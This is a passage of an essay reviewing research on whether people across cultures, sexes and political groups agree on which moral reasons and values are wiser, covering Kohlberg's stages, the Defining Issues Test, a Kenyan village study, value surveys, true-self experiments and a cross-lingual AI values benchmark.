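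Hofmann and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence of any stage order. They blamed the DIT rather than Kohlberg's theory, suggesting that the test may not measure what it is supposed to. That is possible, but finding the order on some tests and not on others also counts somewhat against the theory.

Boom and Molenaar (1989), in *A developmental model of hierarchical stage structure in objective moral judgements*, offer a way to reconcile the two studies. In their model, people rate the stages below their own in order but treat all higher stages alike. The full order would then appear only in a sample where everyone had reached the highest stage. Seminarians and moral philosophers probably come closer to that than education students do. The later sorting study fits this pattern, since participants ordered the lower stages much more consistently than the higher ones.

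However, this explanation doesn't account for why 5B came below stage 2 in the replication, or why age made no difference. Boom and colleagues describe the 1989 effects as not strong, and note that nobody else had replicated them. If the top of the order appears only among people trained in moral philosophy, they may have learned either to see a real difference in quality or to recognize which kinds of argument their teachers admire. Neither study can distinguish these possibilities.

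### Mature arguments for opposite choices

In all these studies, researchers wrote or selected the arguments to represent particular stages. Boom and colleagues took theirs from a manual that presents them as typical examples. Their participants mostly recovered an order of moral maturity that Kohlberg and his colleagues had built into the statements. That is still evidence of some agreement, because nobody told the participants about the stages, and they could have sorted the statements quite differently. But they couldn't offer a kind of reason that Kohlberg's scheme leaves out or say that two reasons were equally wise.

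Agreement was also strongest on the easiest comparisons. Most people think fear of punishment is a poor reason for doing anything important. But thoughtful adults care about both keeping a society's laws and protecting individual rights, and Dutch students did not reliably rank either above the other.

Judging an argument is also different from judging a value. In their own experiment, Nisan and Koriat asked 49 Israeli high school pupils to choose between two actions in each of several dilemmas. A month later, the pupils reread eight of the dilemmas, this time with the decision already made, and gave the best justification they could for it. Two trained judges scored the answers by stage. The pupils' justifications scored 23 points higher, or about a quarter of a stage, when they agreed with the decision than when they disagreed.

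In every dilemma, the justifications for one of the two actions were also at a higher stage than those for the other, whether or not the pupils agreed with that action. But on average only 55% of the pupils had chosen it, and in three of the eight dilemmas most had chosen the other one.

Kohlberg's manual gives examples at every stage for both sides of each dilemma, and the woman choosing a career could likewise have less or more developed reasons for either choice. She could obey her parents to keep her allowance, or because a society needs families whose members can rely on each other. She could follow her own judgment because she would earn more, or because everyone has a right to direct their own life. A panel could unanimously rank the second reason above the first in both cases and still split evenly over whether obeying her parents or following her own judgment is wiser.

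## Do different cultures put moral maturity in the same order?

Kohlberg claimed that, in every culture, people pass through the stages in the same order and those who understand two stages regard the later one as more mature. The first claim could be true without the second. A Kenyan farmer, for example, could pass through every stage in the expected order and still think that a son who talks about his rights is immature. Only the second claim concerns agreement. Research in which Dutch and Russian students sorted moral arguments tested it in two countries with schools, courts and written laws. Most research elsewhere has tested the first claim.

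### Which stages appear everywhere?

John Snarey published the first large review, *Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development*, in 1985. It covered 45 studies in 27 countries, all based on Kohlberg's dilemma interviews. Snarey and Samuelson (2014) write in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* that researchers had found the first four stages in virtually all cultural groups, and some post-conventional reasoning in complex societies with developed school systems, including India, Japan and Taiwan.

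The upper stages were much rarer outside such societies. Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981), in *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning*, list research from Kenya, Turkey, the Bahamas, British Honduras, Nigeria and India suggesting that adults in small traditional communities do not use stages 5 and 6 or reason mainly at stage 4. Edwards (1985) points out in *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of “Ethical Discourse”* that the upper stages are also unevenly spread across social classes within Western countries.

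*Moral Judgment Development across Cultures*, a second review, published in 2007 by John Gibbs, Karen Basinger, Rebecca Grime and Snarey, covered 75 studies from 23 countries. These studies used Gibbs's shorter questionnaire, in which people rate how important it is to keep a promise, help one's parents or save a life, and explain why. In very different countries, scores generally rose with age as more mature reasons replaced less mature ones. But by "mature" Gibbs means stages 3 and 4. He had argued since the 1970s that stages 5 and 6 are reflections about morality, which depend more on education and cultural background than on growing up, and his questionnaire has no separate stages above 4. The review therefore supports the order up to stage 4 but doesn't test it beyond that.

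Snarey worked on both reviews and, like Gibbs, had done research with Kohlberg, so neither review came from an outsider. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also concluded that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally.

A study that interviews teenagers and adults once can show that the adults score higher, but not that nobody skipped a stage. To show that, researchers have to interview the same people again as they get older, as Snarey, Reimer and Kohlberg did with adolescents on Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements). Such studies take years, and there are far fewer of them.

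### From an interview to a stage score

A study from western Kenya shows how much work goes into one of these scores. Harkness and colleagues interviewed 12 men in Kokwet, a Kipsigis community of 54 households. They adapted three of Kohlberg's stories. In one, a father tells his son he may keep the money he earns, then asks for it. In another, one brother steals from a shop while the other cheats a trusting old man out of the same amount. The third was a version of the Heinz dilemma. The researchers told each man these were cases he might hear at a meeting to settle a local dispute.

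A bilingual student translated the recordings into English, and Harkness corrected the translations. Scorers then matched each man's arguments to the closest examples in Kohlberg's manual. Misunderstanding a single phrase can lead to the wrong match. For example, several men said of a father that "he must educate him", meaning that a father must pay the school fees, but a scorer might have thought they meant that fathers should guide their sons morally. Edwards, who knew Kenya, explained such phrases to the scorers.

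Two experts scored the interviews independently. Their scores correlated at 0.77, and no man's two scores differed by more than half a stage. The correlation is more informative because the men's scores ranged only from 257 to 321, on a scale with 100 points per stage. With a range that narrow, two scorers could hardly have differed by much more than half a stage.

Scorers trained in different methods also tend to agree. In 2001 Theo Dawson reported in a newsletter of the Jean Piaget Society on eight expert scorers who thought aloud as they worked. Two used manuals of Kohlberg's type. The other six used a content-free method, which considers only how abstract a person's ideas are and how the person combines them, regardless of what the person believes. The two groups' average scores were within one full level of each other 97.6% of the time. In another of Dawson's studies, with 378 moral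 interviews, scores from Kohlberg's manual and from the content-free method correlated at 0.92 after correction for measurement error.

This is fairly good evidence that Kohlberg's manual does more than reward favourite phrases. It also suggests that the manual mostly measures complexity, which is not the same as wisdom, since people can argue intricately for a cruel law or say something wise in a few words.

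Dawson's work casts some doubt on the lower stages too, although Edwards reports that researchers had found stages 1 and 2 easy to recognise in every culture tested. When Dawson and a colleague compared the two methods on 637 interviews, the scores agreed within half a level 84 to 89% of the time in the upper range but only 50 to 61% of the time around stage 2. Dawson suspects that Kohlberg drew the lower boundaries badly because his youngest participants were already 10. The broad order can still hold, but the lower stages are less exact than the reviews suggest.

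### Who is respected in Kokwet?

The Kokwet study is also one of the few with any evidence on whether people outside the West rank moral reasoning as Kohlberg did. Neighbours often called on six of the 12 men to settle disputes. The other six were similar in age, schooling, religion and wealth, but nobody sought them out for this. The researchers also asked the men to name the most respected and honest men in the community.

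The leaders scored higher than their counterparts in five of the six pairs. Across all 12 men, the number of nominations correlated at 0.72 with the moral reasoning score. With so few men, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.92, and the correlation is probably inflated because the researchers had picked half of the men for being unusually respected. Edwards describes a similar result from Papua New Guinea, where Ann Tietjen and Lawrence Walker interviewed 22 men. The village leaders used more stage 3 reasoning than the others, who used more stage 2.

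One of the Kokwet men without a following said that the boy should hand over the money because his father is "a big person". One of the leaders, by contrast, said that when children do what you tell them, it is because the order is fair. Most people would probably prefer the leader's answer, wherever they live.

Still, the villagers were choosing men, and may have admired their tact or honesty more than their arguments. The differences also lay mainly between stages 2 and 3, where agreement is easiest. The leaders mostly reached the same conclusion as the other men. Eleven of the 12 men, including five of the six leaders, said that the boy should give his father the money. For the woman choosing a career, Kohlberg's order suggests that a more mature person relies less on "do what my parents wish". But in Kokwet the more mature reasoners supported the father as firmly as the others did, though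 because sharing keeps a family united rather than because he is bigger.

None of the men used stage 5 or 6. Harkness and colleagues attribute this to how Kokwet settles disputes. The purpose of a meeting is to get two neighbours living peacefully together again, and public opinion is the only means of enforcement. Stage 5 assumes a fixed code of law and a government separate from the people who run it, so the researchers conclude that the upper stages are an abstraction from Western legal history. That explains well why nobody in Kokwet talks about social contracts. But people can lack an idea simply because they have had no occasion to think of it, so the explanation doesn't settle whether a social-contract argument would be better than the ones they use.

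### Answers that did not fit the manual

Another possibility is that some adults did reason at the highest level, but the manual did not cover their kind of reasoning. Snarey collected answers that were complete and clear but fitted none of the manual's descriptions. Edwards reports that people whose answers were hard to score typically used arguments from one stage while taking the social perspective of the next.

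Several of these answers came from kibbutz members. Asked about the stolen drug, one said that the community, not the druggist, should control such a medicine and make it available to everyone who needs it. Scorers using the manual look for what Heinz owes his wife, the druggist and the law, but this member was questioning why a druggist should own the drug at all. The researchers first scored some of the kibbutz members' collectivist arguments as stage 4, and later decided that they were fully stage 5. A man in Papua New Guinea blamed the whole village, saying that if nobody had helped the husband and he stole to save his wife, then "we" had caused the problem.

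The anthropologist Richard Shweder is the best-known critic of the manual. In *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1990) compared children and adults in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar with families near the University of Chicago. Their list of possible wrongs included some particular to India, such as a widow eating fish, or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. An American might well see the haircut as a matter of custom, while an orthodox Hindu can see it as a grave failure towards the dead.

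In a separate paper, Shweder and Nancy Much analysed an interview with a Hindu man they called Babaji. Babaji held that the husband must not steal the drug. In his view, stealing is a sin under dharma, the order of duty that governs the world, so there is no virtue in saving a life that way. The interviewer pressed him several times, and he defended his position with some skill. A scorer working from the manual would tend to class this as conventional, since Babaji was defending a rule of his religion. Shweder and Much replied that he was appealing to a law above any society, as Kohlberg's highest stages require, though he didn't think that law was about individual rights.

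Chinese critics have made a related objection. Dora Dien argued in 1982 that Kohlberg's ideal is a person who decides alone which claim should take priority, whereas the Confucian tradition prefers to reconcile the people involved. On Dien's account, someone who answers the Heinz dilemma by proposing another talk with the druggist may have understood it best, though an interviewer may think they are avoiding the question. The same would be true of the career chooser who spends a year persuading her parents.

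Researchers have tried to write better dilemmas. In Taiwan, Benjamin Lee found that Chinese thinkers had debated for centuries whether an act can be filial if it benefits one's parents but is otherwise wrong. He asked people, for instance, whether a good son should testify against a father who is spying for the communists. In Kenya, Edwards used the story of Daniel, whose brother paid for his schooling. The brother has had an accident and can't work, and their parents want Daniel to pay his nephew's school fees, but Daniel can't afford fees for both his nephew and his own son. One follow-up question is whether a grown son has to obey all his parents' wishes.

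Edwards expected people in such societies to understand obligations between relatives better than Americans do, which is plausible. But not all of them put the wider family first. Many of her informants, from different ethnic groups, quoted proverbs that favoured Daniel's own son. One proverb said that if you are holding a baby and sparks from a fire land on you both, you brush the sparks off yourself first. *Moral Development in Culture* reports that anthropologists and developmental psychologists have criticised cultural psychology more broadly for sorting whole continents into individualists and collectivists. They argue that people everywhere care about both independence and their ties to others.

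### Does the Kohlbergian reply succeed?

Kohlberg's defenders accept much of this. Edwards argues that researchers can extend the manual with interviews from more places, because it came from real interviews, and that the kibbutz answers show they can revise their scoring. Snarey and Samuelson report that research with non-Western groups has found a "pluralistic array of genuine ethical principles" beyond those in the manual, but they maintain that the sequence stays the same. *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* likewise describes a fixed sequence across more than 30 societies, with different end points.

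This is a good answer to the charge that the theory makes non-Western adults look immature, but it gives up much of the claim about judgment. If communal ownership, Hindu duty and individual rights can all belong to the highest level, the theory no longer ranks them, and these are the principles people most need help ranking. The scoring could also become circular, because a researcher who is sure that every society has post-conventional thinkers can usually interpret a wise old man's answer as post-conventional. Settling the new rules before scoring the next interviews would reduce that risk.

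Kohlberg defended his theory more narrowly, as an account of how people reason about justice, and conceded that his dilemmas neglected special obligations to family and friends. That protects the theory, but it also means a Confucian can accept every stage and still regard justice as a minor part of maturity.

The evidence supports the claim about development up to stage 3, and somewhat less firmly up to stage 4. The claim that people everywhere judge later stages more mature has support only for the lowest stages, from the sorting study and a few dozen men in Kenya and Papua New Guinea. Researchers could test this claim directly by asking people in Kokwet, Taipei and Bhubaneswar to sort the same arguments, including some written by local people. Edwards is hopeful about the results because she thinks people from different traditions understand each other's moral arguments quite easily, and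 that competent judges might agree on a limited range of acceptable moral systems. But she accepts that cultures order some values differently and that reasoning cannot settle all these differences.

### Values that most countries rank highly

Surveys of values seem to show much more agreement. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared average ratings of Schwartz's ten basic values, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, teachers from 56 and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest, and security, conformity, achievement and hedonism fell in between. In 83% of the samples, the order of the values correlated at 0.80 or more with the order for all the samples together.

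That is impressive, but it leaves room for important disagreements. Suppose the shared order has self-direction in second place and conformity in fifth, and one country reverses these two and agrees about everything else. Each value has moved three places, so the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 18) / 990 = 0.89

which is comfortably above 0.80. This country would count as sharing the common order although, on average, its people put conformity above independence. That is roughly the disagreement over whether the career chooser should do as her parents wish.

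Later research found the clearest cultural differences in conformity. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, examined surveys of people from more than 60 countries. On most values, people within a country differed from each other much more than countries did. Conformity was the only value that appeared to be shared within cultures.

The averages also hide disagreement within a country, as in the twelve-country wisdom study. A value can rank highly partly because the questionnaire describes it in attractive words. In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz found that a short version of the questionnaire lacked the scalar invariance needed to compare averages across 20 countries.

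Newer data suggest that agreement has weakened on some subjects. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that countries had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. For example, Australians and Pakistanis once named obedience about equally often as something children should learn, but it has since become less popular in Australia and more popular in Pakistan. If moral maturity meant arriving at one set of priorities as a country gets richer and better educated, we would expect more convergence than this.

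Even if every country ranked the values identically, that would not show that people agree about wisdom. The surveys measure how important each value is in a person's own life, which may differ from what that person thinks is wise, as the right-wing Austrians' answers about security showed. Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared order by what societies need to function, such as members who cooperate and work. A value could help every society function and still be the less wise one to follow in a particular case.

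The surveys also don't measure how people act on a value in a particular situation. A mother in Lahore and a mother in Melbourne may both put benevolence first, but one shows it by choosing her daughter's career and the other by keeping her opinion of that career to herself. Each may think the other has something to learn.

### Native speakers judging the same kind of answer

AI researchers have begun to collect moral judgments in many languages, which could provide better evidence. For *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), Shivani Kumar and David Jurgens gave people moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and asked them to choose between actions and identify the principles behind their choice. This task is closer to Kohlberg's interviews than to a comparison of two values, because participants can explain their own choices without ranking anyone else's reasons.

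Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, built a test called X-Value from 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages, on subjects such as religion, migration and gender equality. Native speakers judged whether the values in each answer were appropriate. Two people annotated the answers in each language, and a third tried to resolve any differences. The researchers replaced items when the differences could not be resolved.

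That is a sensible way to build a test for AI models, but it removes the disagreement that would be most interesting here. The final labels don't show whether the first two annotators differed on 5% of the items or on 40%. The researchers also checked annotators against AI models. They included some answers that three models had all judged inappropriate, and accepted a language's annotations only if the native speaker also judged more than 95% of these inappropriate. In a language with all seven subject areas there were 70 such answers, so an annotator could approve at most three. A speaker whose values differed from the models' on these answers would have looked careless.

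Chen and colleagues report figures for agreement between countries, which they got by having one AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, play ten people of different nationalities and judge 500 items. Every pair of these characters agreed on less than 90% of the items, and the German and Arab characters agreed on less than 70%. These figures measure agreement between the model's portrayals of different nationalities, not between real people.

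The instructions also partly determine the result in advance, as scoring manuals do in wisdom research. On subjects with no common standard, annotators had to check whether an answer left out viewpoints or pushed only one. Suppose an answer tells the career chooser that a good daughter obeys. An annotator in Karachi who agrees and one in Berlin who finds the advice appalling could both mark the answer inappropriate because it is one-sided.

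## Do people call a value wiser because their own group holds it?

Raters who share a country and a language can still differ in their politics, and a rater may call a value wiser mainly because people like her hold it. If raters often do this, a panel's verdict depends on who sits on it. Psychologists have looked for this bias in tests of moral reasoning and in people's judgments of others, including public figures and strangers who change.

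### Answering the test as someone else

Kohlberg ranked arguments from individual rights above arguments from law and order. The psychologist Nicholas Emler objected that the same difference separates the political left from the right. A student who says Heinz must not steal because society needs its laws may be less mature than one who puts the wife's life above property, or he may just be more conservative.

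In 1983 Emler, Renwick and Malone tested this with the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which scores people by the considerations they rank as most important. Students who called themselves left-wing, moderate or right-wing took the test once as themselves and once as they thought a radical or a conservative would. When the students answered as themselves, the left-wing group scored highest for post-conventional reasoning. But the moderate and right-wing students' scores rose when they answered as a radical.

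That rise is hard to reconcile with Kohlberg's theory, which holds that people can imitate stages they have left behind but not stages they have yet to reach. A 1975 experiment by Colin McGeorge had seemed to support this claim, because students could lower their DIT scores on request but could not raise them when asked for the most principled answers they could give. Emler's students did raise their scores when the request was political. He and his colleagues inferred that conservative students understand post-conventional statements but rank them low because they disagree with them. They wrote that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing". *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* describes a similar experiment with 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture, and interprets the results as support for Emler.

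A student could also raise her score by elimination. Suppose a conservative student ranks two statements about upholding the law first and second, and two post-conventional statements third and fourth. The post-conventional statements earn 2 + 1 of the dilemma's 10 points. Asked to answer as a radical, she drops the statements about the law, moves the other two up, and fills the gaps with statements about a husband's love. The post-conventional statements now earn 4 + 3 points, so her score for that dilemma rises from 30% to 70% although she has understood nothing new. Adding statements that sound radical but appeal to self-interest would help to separate the two explanations, because someone working by elimination would tend to pick those too.

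Rest and his colleagues disputed Emler's conclusion for years. *What does the DIT measure?* (Thoma, Barnett and colleagues, 1999) was a reply to a second paper from Emler's side. The group's general defence is that DIT scores are related to much besides politics. For example, scores rise with education, and people who score high tend to do better on tests of moral comprehension. This is a fair answer to the claim that the test measures only politics, but a weaker one to the claim that politics accounts for part of the score. Emler can accept that a person has to understand a statement before ranking it first, but he denies that everyone who understands it will rank it first.

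Rest's group also measured moral judgment, political identity and religious ideology separately in 96 members of two churches. Together, the three measures strongly predicted members' opinions on human rights issues (multiple correlation 0.79), and the group concluded that neither moral judgment nor ideology reduces to the other. But a high joint correlation doesn't by itself show how much moral judgment adds to the other two measures.

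In *Moral Judgment, Authoritarianism, and Ethnocentrism*, van IJzendoorn found that people further to the right scored lower on moral judgment in two Dutch samples, but the relationship was weaker than we would expect if moral reasoning and politics were the same thing. The correlation was −0.18 among university students, which could be chance, and −0.33 among high school pupils. Even the larger correlation means that political position accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores. However, he used a multiple-choice test related to Gibbs's questionnaire, and the university students averaged 388, where 400 corresponds to stage 4, while Emler's argument mainly concerns the step above stage 4.

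*Moral Judgment, Personality, and Attitude to Authority*, which used the DIT, found that adolescents' scores were unrelated to their attitudes toward their mothers, their fathers, the police or the government, but that more conservative adolescents scored lower.

Emler's phrase "one and the same thing" looks too strong, but he was probably right that politics affects the choice between stage 4 and stage 5. The Dutch students who sorted moral arguments by sophistication couldn't reliably order those two stages either. If people on both sides understand the arguments and still rank them differently, explaining the arguments more clearly won't make them agree.

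### Which change shows the real person?

A rater who reads about someone moving from one value to another has to decide whether the person grew. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied a related judgment by asking observers whether a change in someone's behavior reflected that person's "true self", the deepest part of who they are. Observers tended to say it did when they approved of the change, and their approval depended on their own values.

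Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of these experiments with 803 Americans. Each participant read about people who differed from them in almost every way and who had changed some behavior. In the first experiment, the changes were plainly good, plainly bad or neutral (such as switching from one kind of computer to another). Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how true the person was now being to the deepest aspects of their being. Good changes averaged 6.81, neutral ones 5.74 and bad ones 5.23.

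The second experiment used eight changes in a person that divide people politically. Four were conservative: from gay to straight, from atheist to religious, from unpatriotic to patriotic, and from promiscuous to monogamous. Four were liberal: from denying global warming to supporting the environment, from sexist to egalitarian, from greedy to generous, and from vandalising abortion clinics to leaving them alone. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of living.

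| | Liberals (414) | Independents (160) | Conservatives (218) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal changes | 6.11 | 5.75 | 5.57 |
| Conservative changes | 4.89 | 5.64 | 6.63 |

Liberals rated the liberal changes higher than the conservative ones, and conservatives did the reverse. The two groups disagreed much more about the conservative changes. Given the spread of ratings, a randomly chosen conservative would rate the conservative changes higher than a randomly chosen liberal would about 81% of the time, compared with about 61% for a liberal rating the liberal changes higher than a conservative would.

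The choice of examples may explain much of that asymmetry. Most conservatives approve of generosity and disapprove of vandalism, so almost anyone would consider two of the four "liberal" changes improvements. But few liberals think that a gay man who becomes straight has improved. If the researchers had used support for open borders instead of generosity, the liberal changes would probably have divided people as sharply as the conservative ones.

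The political effect was also far larger than in the original study. The interaction between people's politics and the direction of the change accounted for 35% of the variance left after other effects, compared with 4% in 2014. Americans may have become more divided by 2022, when Lee and Feldman collected their data. Lee and Feldman also let participants call themselves independents, whereas the original study made everyone choose a side, so their liberals and conservatives were probably more committed.

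Lee and Feldman asked how well each change fitted social norms. In the political experiment, these answers correlated only weakly with true-self ratings (0.21 for the liberal changes and 0.16 for the conservative ones), so participants weren't simply reporting what society approves of.

### Finding yourself and growing wiser

These experiments come closest to testing partisan bias in wiser-than judgments. In the experiments, as in wiser-than judgments, an observer hears that a stranger has moved from X to Y and says whether the move was a kind of progress. In both, she can easily answer the simpler question of whether she prefers Y instead. Someone who believes that faith is the centre of a good life will tend to think that a new convert has found himself, and will probably also think that he has grown wiser.

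But people mostly become wiser by learning, often from others, and the true-self question treats what they learn as superficial. In one version, participants had to say whether a change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self", defined as what the person had learned from society or others. An adult who learned patience from her grandmother has grown wiser by most people's standards, but under this definition her patience is part of her surface self.

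Participants did not always attribute good changes to the true self more often than bad ones. When a boss changed for the better, they rated the change as very good, 76 on a scale from −100 to 100, but only 44% attributed it to the boss's true self, compared with 59% when the boss changed for the worse. They may have suspected that the improved boss had taken a training course. On the nine-point scale, participants attributed the good change to the true self slightly more than the bad one, so the result depends on how the researchers asked the question.

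The vignettes also didn't say why the person had changed, and some participants complained that they couldn't judge the person's true self without knowing. But the stories used to build the moral graph described what the narrator had learned. Giving a reason might bring liberals and conservatives closer, for example if the convert explains that church taught him to look after his neighbours. Nobody has tested the political changes with and without reasons, so the size of the partisan gap in the true-self experiments is a poor guide to its size in wiser-than judgments. The direction of the gap is probably the same.

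What observers believe about a person's true self also affects what they think that person values. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects these beliefs to judgments about a person's values, happiness and weakness of will. A rater might therefore decide that the career chooser never really valued obedience and has merely stopped pretending. Under the definition that Klingefjord and colleagues used for their moral graph, that wouldn't count as moving to a wiser value, because there was no earlier value for the new one to preserve.

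### The same test in four countries

De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, asked people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia about the good, bad and neutral changes. They chose the last three countries because people there tend to describe themselves more through their relationships, as the study's participants did. In all four countries, people attributed good changes to the true self more than bad ones, by a similar amount.

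The researchers also tested Americans with a low opinion of humanity, who were more likely than others to predict that a reformed character would relapse. But even those with the highest misanthropy scores rated improvements as more expressive of the true self than deteriorations (5.92 versus 4.10 out of 9).

The samples outside the United States came from universities, and 68 of the 170 Singaporeans failed an attention check. More importantly, hardly anyone disputes which of the moral changes were improvements, since they were changes such as starting or ceasing to mistreat ethnic minorities. The results suggest that people in very different places interpret an agreed improvement in the same way. They don't show that Russians and Americans agree about which changes concerning religion or sexuality are improvements.

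De Freitas and colleagues describe an American experiment in which participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but also wanted to sleep with men. Liberals were more likely to see the desire as his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way. Both groups read the same facts and shared the idea that the better part of him was the real one, but they disagreed about which part was better.

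### Does the order of stages undervalue care?

Critics have argued that Kohlberg's order reflects gender as well as politics. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan pointed out that he had developed the theory by interviewing boys. She argued that his scoring favored reasoning from principles, which she thought more common among men, over reasoning about relationships, which she thought more common among women. For example, a woman who would steal the drug because she cannot abandon someone she loves gives a stage 3 reason, while a man who appeals to a right to life may reach stage 5.

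Gilligan based her own account of how care matures on 29 women who were considering abortions. A woman first looks after herself, then equates goodness with self-sacrifice, and finally takes responsibility for a choice that counts her own needs along with other people's. For the career chooser, this order is fairly close to Kohlberg's. "Do what my parents wish" would usually belong to the middle level and "weigh my parents' wishes with my own judgment" to the last, although Gilligan would describe them in terms of care and Kohlberg in terms of rights.

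Lawrence Walker replied with reviews of the studies comparing the sexes. In the first, published in 1984, males scored clearly higher in only a handful of more than 100 samples. He argued that sex differences among adults tended to appear where the men had more education or better jobs. On the DIT, women on average score slightly higher than men. So the evidence is strongly against the claim that Kohlberg's tests put women at a lower stage.

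The tests could still undervalue care. If men and women appeal to relationships about equally often, a scoring manual that undervalues such appeals will lower both sexes' scores by the same amount, and Walker's comparison will show no difference between them. Walker answers the charge of bias against women in his reviews, but he doesn't settle whether care belongs lower in the order.

The sexes differ a little in what they emphasise. In a meta-analysis, Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde found that females used care reasoning more, by 0.28 standard deviations, and males used justice reasoning more, by 0.19. The difference in care reasoning means that a randomly chosen woman would use more of it than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. These figures measure how often people give each kind of reason, and someone can give reasons of care in most dilemmas but still agree that a right to life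 outweighs them in the Heinz dilemma. Nothing in these reviews suggests that women as a group would rank two values in the opposite order from men as a group.

### Reagan, Mother Teresa and 38 others

Political groups may agree more about admirable people than about contested changes. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz, Walker and colleagues (2013) took 40 public figures from *Time* magazine's list of the most influential people of the twentieth century. They asked 177 American professors from notably liberal and notably conservative colleges how far each figure was a highly moral person, then asked 222 members of the public the same question.

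They used a statistical model to estimate the ratings given by people at either end of the political scale. Ratings by strong liberals and strong conservatives correlated at 0.35 among professors and 0.76 among the public. The liberal professors' three most moral figures were Nelson Mandela, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, while the conservative professors' were Mother Teresa, Ronald Reagan and Pope John Paul II. The liberal and conservative top 15 lists shared seven people among professors and nine among the public.

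Frimer and colleagues stress that Reagan is unusual. More conservative professors rated him higher, by 0.65 points for each step on the seven-point political scale. That makes a gap of 3.9 points between the two political extremes, on a rating scale from −3 to 3. The gap was 0.6 for Mother Teresa and almost nothing for Hitler. The correlation therefore depends on how many people on the list are rated differently by liberals and conservatives, as Reagan is, and how many are rated alike, as Hitler is. *Time* chose the people for their influence, so at least the psychologists didn't choose them for being controversial or uncontroversial.

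The professors' lower agreement shows that recruiting better-informed raters will not necessarily increase agreement. Professors know more about Margaret Thatcher than most people do, but they also tend to have firmer political commitments. Members of the public who are only moderately familiar with her may rely on her general reputation.

To explain these opinions, the researchers used Haidt's moral foundations, five broad concerns that he and his colleagues believe people are born ready to develop. A separate group of 100 professors had rated how far each figure promoted or undermined each foundation. Liberals and conservatives agreed closely on these ratings, with correlations from 0.84 for fairness to 0.98 for authority. The table shows how strongly the model estimates that promoting a foundation was linked to seeming moral, for professors at the two extremes.

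| Foundation | Strong liberals | Strong conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Fairness | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| Authority | −0.71 | 0.21 |

Care, fairness and purity scored highest among both liberals and conservatives. The figures for loyalty, and for authority among conservatives, were too close to zero to count as effects. The two groups disagreed most about authority, because liberals saw people who promoted it as less moral.

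The liberals' dislike of authority may partly be a dislike of tyrants. Figures who promoted authority tended to undermine fairness (r = −0.71), and the model behind the table includes only one foundation at a time, so it can't separate the two. But this overlap can't explain why conservatives, who rated the same people, showed no such dislike. The conservative column is less certain, because the professors were slightly liberal on average even at the conservative colleges, so the estimate for strong conservatives comes from relatively few people.

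These results look very different from those in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), which reports four studies in which liberals favored care and fairness over the other three foundations and conservatives weighted all five more equally. Part of the reason may be how the researchers asked the question. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale had people compare specific violations of the foundations, and found that political opponents made very similar choices. They argue that disagreement over abstract principles need not mean different moral intuitions. For example, someone can say in a survey that respect for authority matters greatly to morality and still think that cruelty to a child is worse than disrespect to a judge.

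Comparing two values falls somewhere between these tasks, because a values card is more concrete than "authority" but less concrete than a particular insult. Researchers should expect less political disagreement the closer they keep the comparison to a specific case, unless the case is itself a political symbol like Reagan.

### When groups disagree about the order

A panel's majority verdict depends much less on how strongly each group favors a value than on whether the groups favor the same one. Suppose 80% of liberals and 60% of conservatives call a change wiser. Any mix of the two groups will then produce a majority for "wiser". If only 30% of conservatives call it wiser, the majority disappears once liberals make up less than 40% of the panel, so the researchers in effect decide the result by choosing whom to invite.

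On present evidence, differences between the sexes do not reverse the order in which people rank the two values. Neither do differences between countries over plain improvements, or most political differences over care and fairness. Liberals and conservatives do reverse the order on religion, sexuality and patriotism. They probably also reverse it on the choice between upholding the law and protecting individual rights, if Emler's students were showing their politics when they answered as themselves. A pooled result on any of these topics should appear alongside each group's result.

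A reversed order still doesn't prove that people call a value wiser *because* their group holds it. A conservative may see a religious conversion as growth because she believes in God, and she may be a conservative for the same reason. Researchers could test for loyalty directly by giving all raters the same story but telling half that the narrator is a Republican and half that she is a Democrat. There is some reason to expect an effect, since Dolan (2019) reports in *Ingroup-versus-outgroup thinking warps the moral principles of liberals and conservatives* that liberals and conservatives both apply their moral principles more consistently to members of their own political group.

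The woman choosing a career is a borderline case. Obeying one's parents is a matter of authority, the foundation that divided Frimer's raters most. But in the Austrian research on wise people's values, people on the left and right both imagined a wise person who values self-direction more than conformity, and differed only in how much more. Liberals and conservatives like them would probably both think it wiser for her to weigh her parents' wishes than simply to obey them, though the majority would be smaller among conservatives. If her parents wanted her to enter the ministry and she had lost her faith, most of the conservatives might well think it wiser to obey.

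## Can a moral answer seem wiser because of how it is written?

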